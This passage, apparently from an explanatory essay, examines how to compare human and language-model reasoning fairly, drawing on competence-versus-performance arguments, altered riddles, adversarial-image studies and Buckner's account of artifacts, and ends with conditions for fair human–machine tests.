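Boguraev and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to logically unnecessary information may likewise be a strength rather than a flaw. Their experiments don't test this. They show that models pick up what a writer conveys through form, but not that doing so makes a wrong answer reasonable.

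The main weakness of the objection is that a cooperative answer has to serve the speaker's purpose. Someone who asks how to get to a car wash wants a clean car, and advice to leave the car at home defeats that purpose even if the model read the question charitably. Explaining the result of a nonexistent laboratory test does not help the doctor who mentioned it. A cooperative listener who has to guess what the speaker meant can also say so, for example by replying "A square has no volume, but here is the formula for a cube."

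Reading a question charitably therefore excuses some errors much better than others. It is a fair defense of subtracting the small kiwis but a poor one of charging Liam last year's prices when the question asks what he should pay now. It also can't fully explain the riddle results, because people read the same "How is this possible?" and looked for a trick far less often than most of the models did.

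### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows English. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They apparently expect the object to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

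Most researchers already accept half of this point for language models, since they warn that a right answer may come from memory. Millière and Rathkopf complain that few apply it in the other direction, to wrong answers. They describe several obstacles that can hide an ability:

- The test may demand something extra. Researchers can ask a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. The probabilities often reveal a better grasp of grammar than the model's explicit judgments do.
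- The model may not get enough computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds it favored "jars", and after more rounds it favored "glow sticks", which is correct.
- Another process may interfere. Some small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, developed a general method but continued to make errors on new sums until the answers they had memorized earlier faded.

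Interference from memorized answers is a plausible explanation for models' failures on altered riddles. A model may be able to work out that a man who stays one night leaves on Monday, but still give the memorized answer about a horse. This would explain why models improved when Malek and colleagues rewrote altered puzzles in unfamiliar settings.

Giving people more help than models in a test can make their abilities look different when they aren't. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study that found people were better than language models at handling sentences with nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received no such help. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people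 had faced.

Models also seem able to solve some of the altered and distracting problems they fail. Codex could solve nearly every problem that contained an irrelevant sentence if it had enough tries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually solved the car-wash question once Jo gave it general reasoning steps.

Critics have two good answers to the argument that a model may have an ability it fails to show. The first is that users rely on the model's actual answers, so hidden competence doesn't help someone who has followed bad advice. The second is that noticing when a familiar answer no longer fits is part of understanding the new question. A model that gives the memorized answer anyway because it can't notice this lacks some of the ability being tested, unlike a baby who knows what to do but fails because its hands are clumsy.

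Help in the prompt raises a similar difficulty. Lampinen's examples showed the models what the task was, but a warning that some questions are nonsense gives away what the model has to notice. Paired scoring can help distinguish the two.

### When repeated failure counts

The distinction would be useless if it could excuse any failure. Firestone argues that a failure becomes stronger evidence of a missing ability each time researchers remove an obstacle and the failure persists. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability.

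Firestone gives a similar example for machines. In a 2018 study, nine image-recognition networks all scored at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same or different. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Poor visual acuity could not explain the failure, and neither could the number of possible answers, since there were only two. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks.

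Even then, the conclusion covers only systems of that type. Firestone mentions another network design that could do the task inefficiently, by brute force. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. Their experiments suggest that networks might not need feedback mechanisms for visual reasoning, although earlier researchers had thought they did.

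A few of the language failures have persisted under this kind of test. When Yan and colleagues told models to take altered problems literally, most of the gap remained, and DeepSeek R1 still missed most unsolvable problems after seeing an example of one. These results are good evidence that those models lacked some of the necessary ability, but weak evidence that language models in general lack it, because GPT-4.5 recognized more than half of the unsolvable problems with the same help.

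### The same argument about images

Researchers had a similar dispute over image recognition. Changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many took such "adversarial" images as proof that the networks had learned nothing like what people know about pandas.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different explanation, which they tested as follows:

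1. Take a labeled photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. Pick another category at random, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat.
4. Label the photograph "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. But the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, when guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. In a harsher version, every category had one fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs might be "cats", and anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. (Normal training gave 95.3%.)

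The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature as one that correlates with the right label, and a robust feature as one that stays useful when an adversary makes small changes to the image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. The researchers conclude that adversarial images are a "human phenomenon", since the network's patterns are fragile only by a standard of similarity that people chose. They allow that some adversarial images have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some of the patterns are entangled with meaningful features, and so are less alien than they look.

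This is the best argument that a strange error can come from real knowledge. It applies to some odd results with text, such as the near-gibberish from which GPT-4o extracted facts, but it applies poorly to altered problems. Changing Sunday to Monday is a visible edit that makes a different answer correct, whereas the panda is still a panda after an invisible change to the image.

### Do people see what the networks see?

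If people responded to adversarial images as networks do, the networks' errors would be weaker evidence that the two differ. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, they were right 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. The researchers suggest that networks can identify what a pattern looks like but have no way to indicate that it isn't really that object.

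Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found the 88% figure misleading. A person who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

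How often people agreed with the network also depended on the wrong options in the test. The network classified one image with a bright orange curve as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues offered people "volcano" along with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all explain an orange curve. People agreed with the network on 28.5% of the images when given options like these, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the options were random.

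People do respond slightly to some adversarial changes. In another experiment, researchers altered photographs of cats to fool networks whose input passed through a model of the human retina. People who saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds sometimes mistook the cats for dogs, but the changes lowered their accuracy by less than 10%. The dispute is a reason for caution when comparing people with language models, because the same people can seem similar to a machine or very different from it depending on the answer options and how researchers count the answers.

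### Useful patterns that are not the thing itself

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the networks' patterns to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" means green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had prepared people to notice some similarities and not others. A network has no such history and may learn patterns that predict just as well but mean nothing to people.

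Buckner doesn't think this makes the patterns trustworthy. Besides signal and noise, there are artifacts, which carry information but come partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light is, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an object in the scene. Whether something is an artifact also depends on one's purpose, since a film director may want the flare.

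Buckner recommends identifying artifacts by finding their causes, checking whether different methods detect the same pattern, and intervening to see what changes. Buckner used to get a visual disturbance from migraine when cycling through a certain sunny forest. The disturbance predicted the forest perfectly, but medicine that removed it would not have changed the trees.

The same test is easy to apply to the car-wash question. Distance often predicts whether people should walk, but moving the car wash closer doesn't remove the need for the car. A model that relies on distance here has mistaken a useful clue for the thing that matters. Buckner points out that there is often no agreed fact about what an adversarial image "really" shows. Altered problems usually do have a right answer, so critics have a stronger case with them.

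### What a fair comparison needs

Both sides can go wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in a model too readily, with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the refusal to recognize an ability because it doesn't look human. A comparison that guards against both has to meet several conditions:

- People and models get the same questions, instructions, practice and answer options, including a way to object.
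- Both have a similar chance to think before they answer.
- Both know the original problem, or neither does.
- The test includes versions with different correct answers, and the researchers examine which wrong answers each side gives as well as how many.
- Nobody selects the questions because models failed them or because people agreed on them.
- The researchers describe the human group and its incentives. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its averages reflect what paid online workers do at a certain rate of pay. Whether any person can solve a puzzle is a separate question.
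- The researchers repeat the test under easier conditions before they conclude that an ability is missing.

None of the human comparisons described so far meets all of these conditions. The riddle study meets more than most, but people answered both kinds of riddle in one sitting, so they could notice that some were plain questions. The models received each riddle separately. Giving them a similar mixture in one conversation would show how much of people's advantage came from seeing both kinds together.
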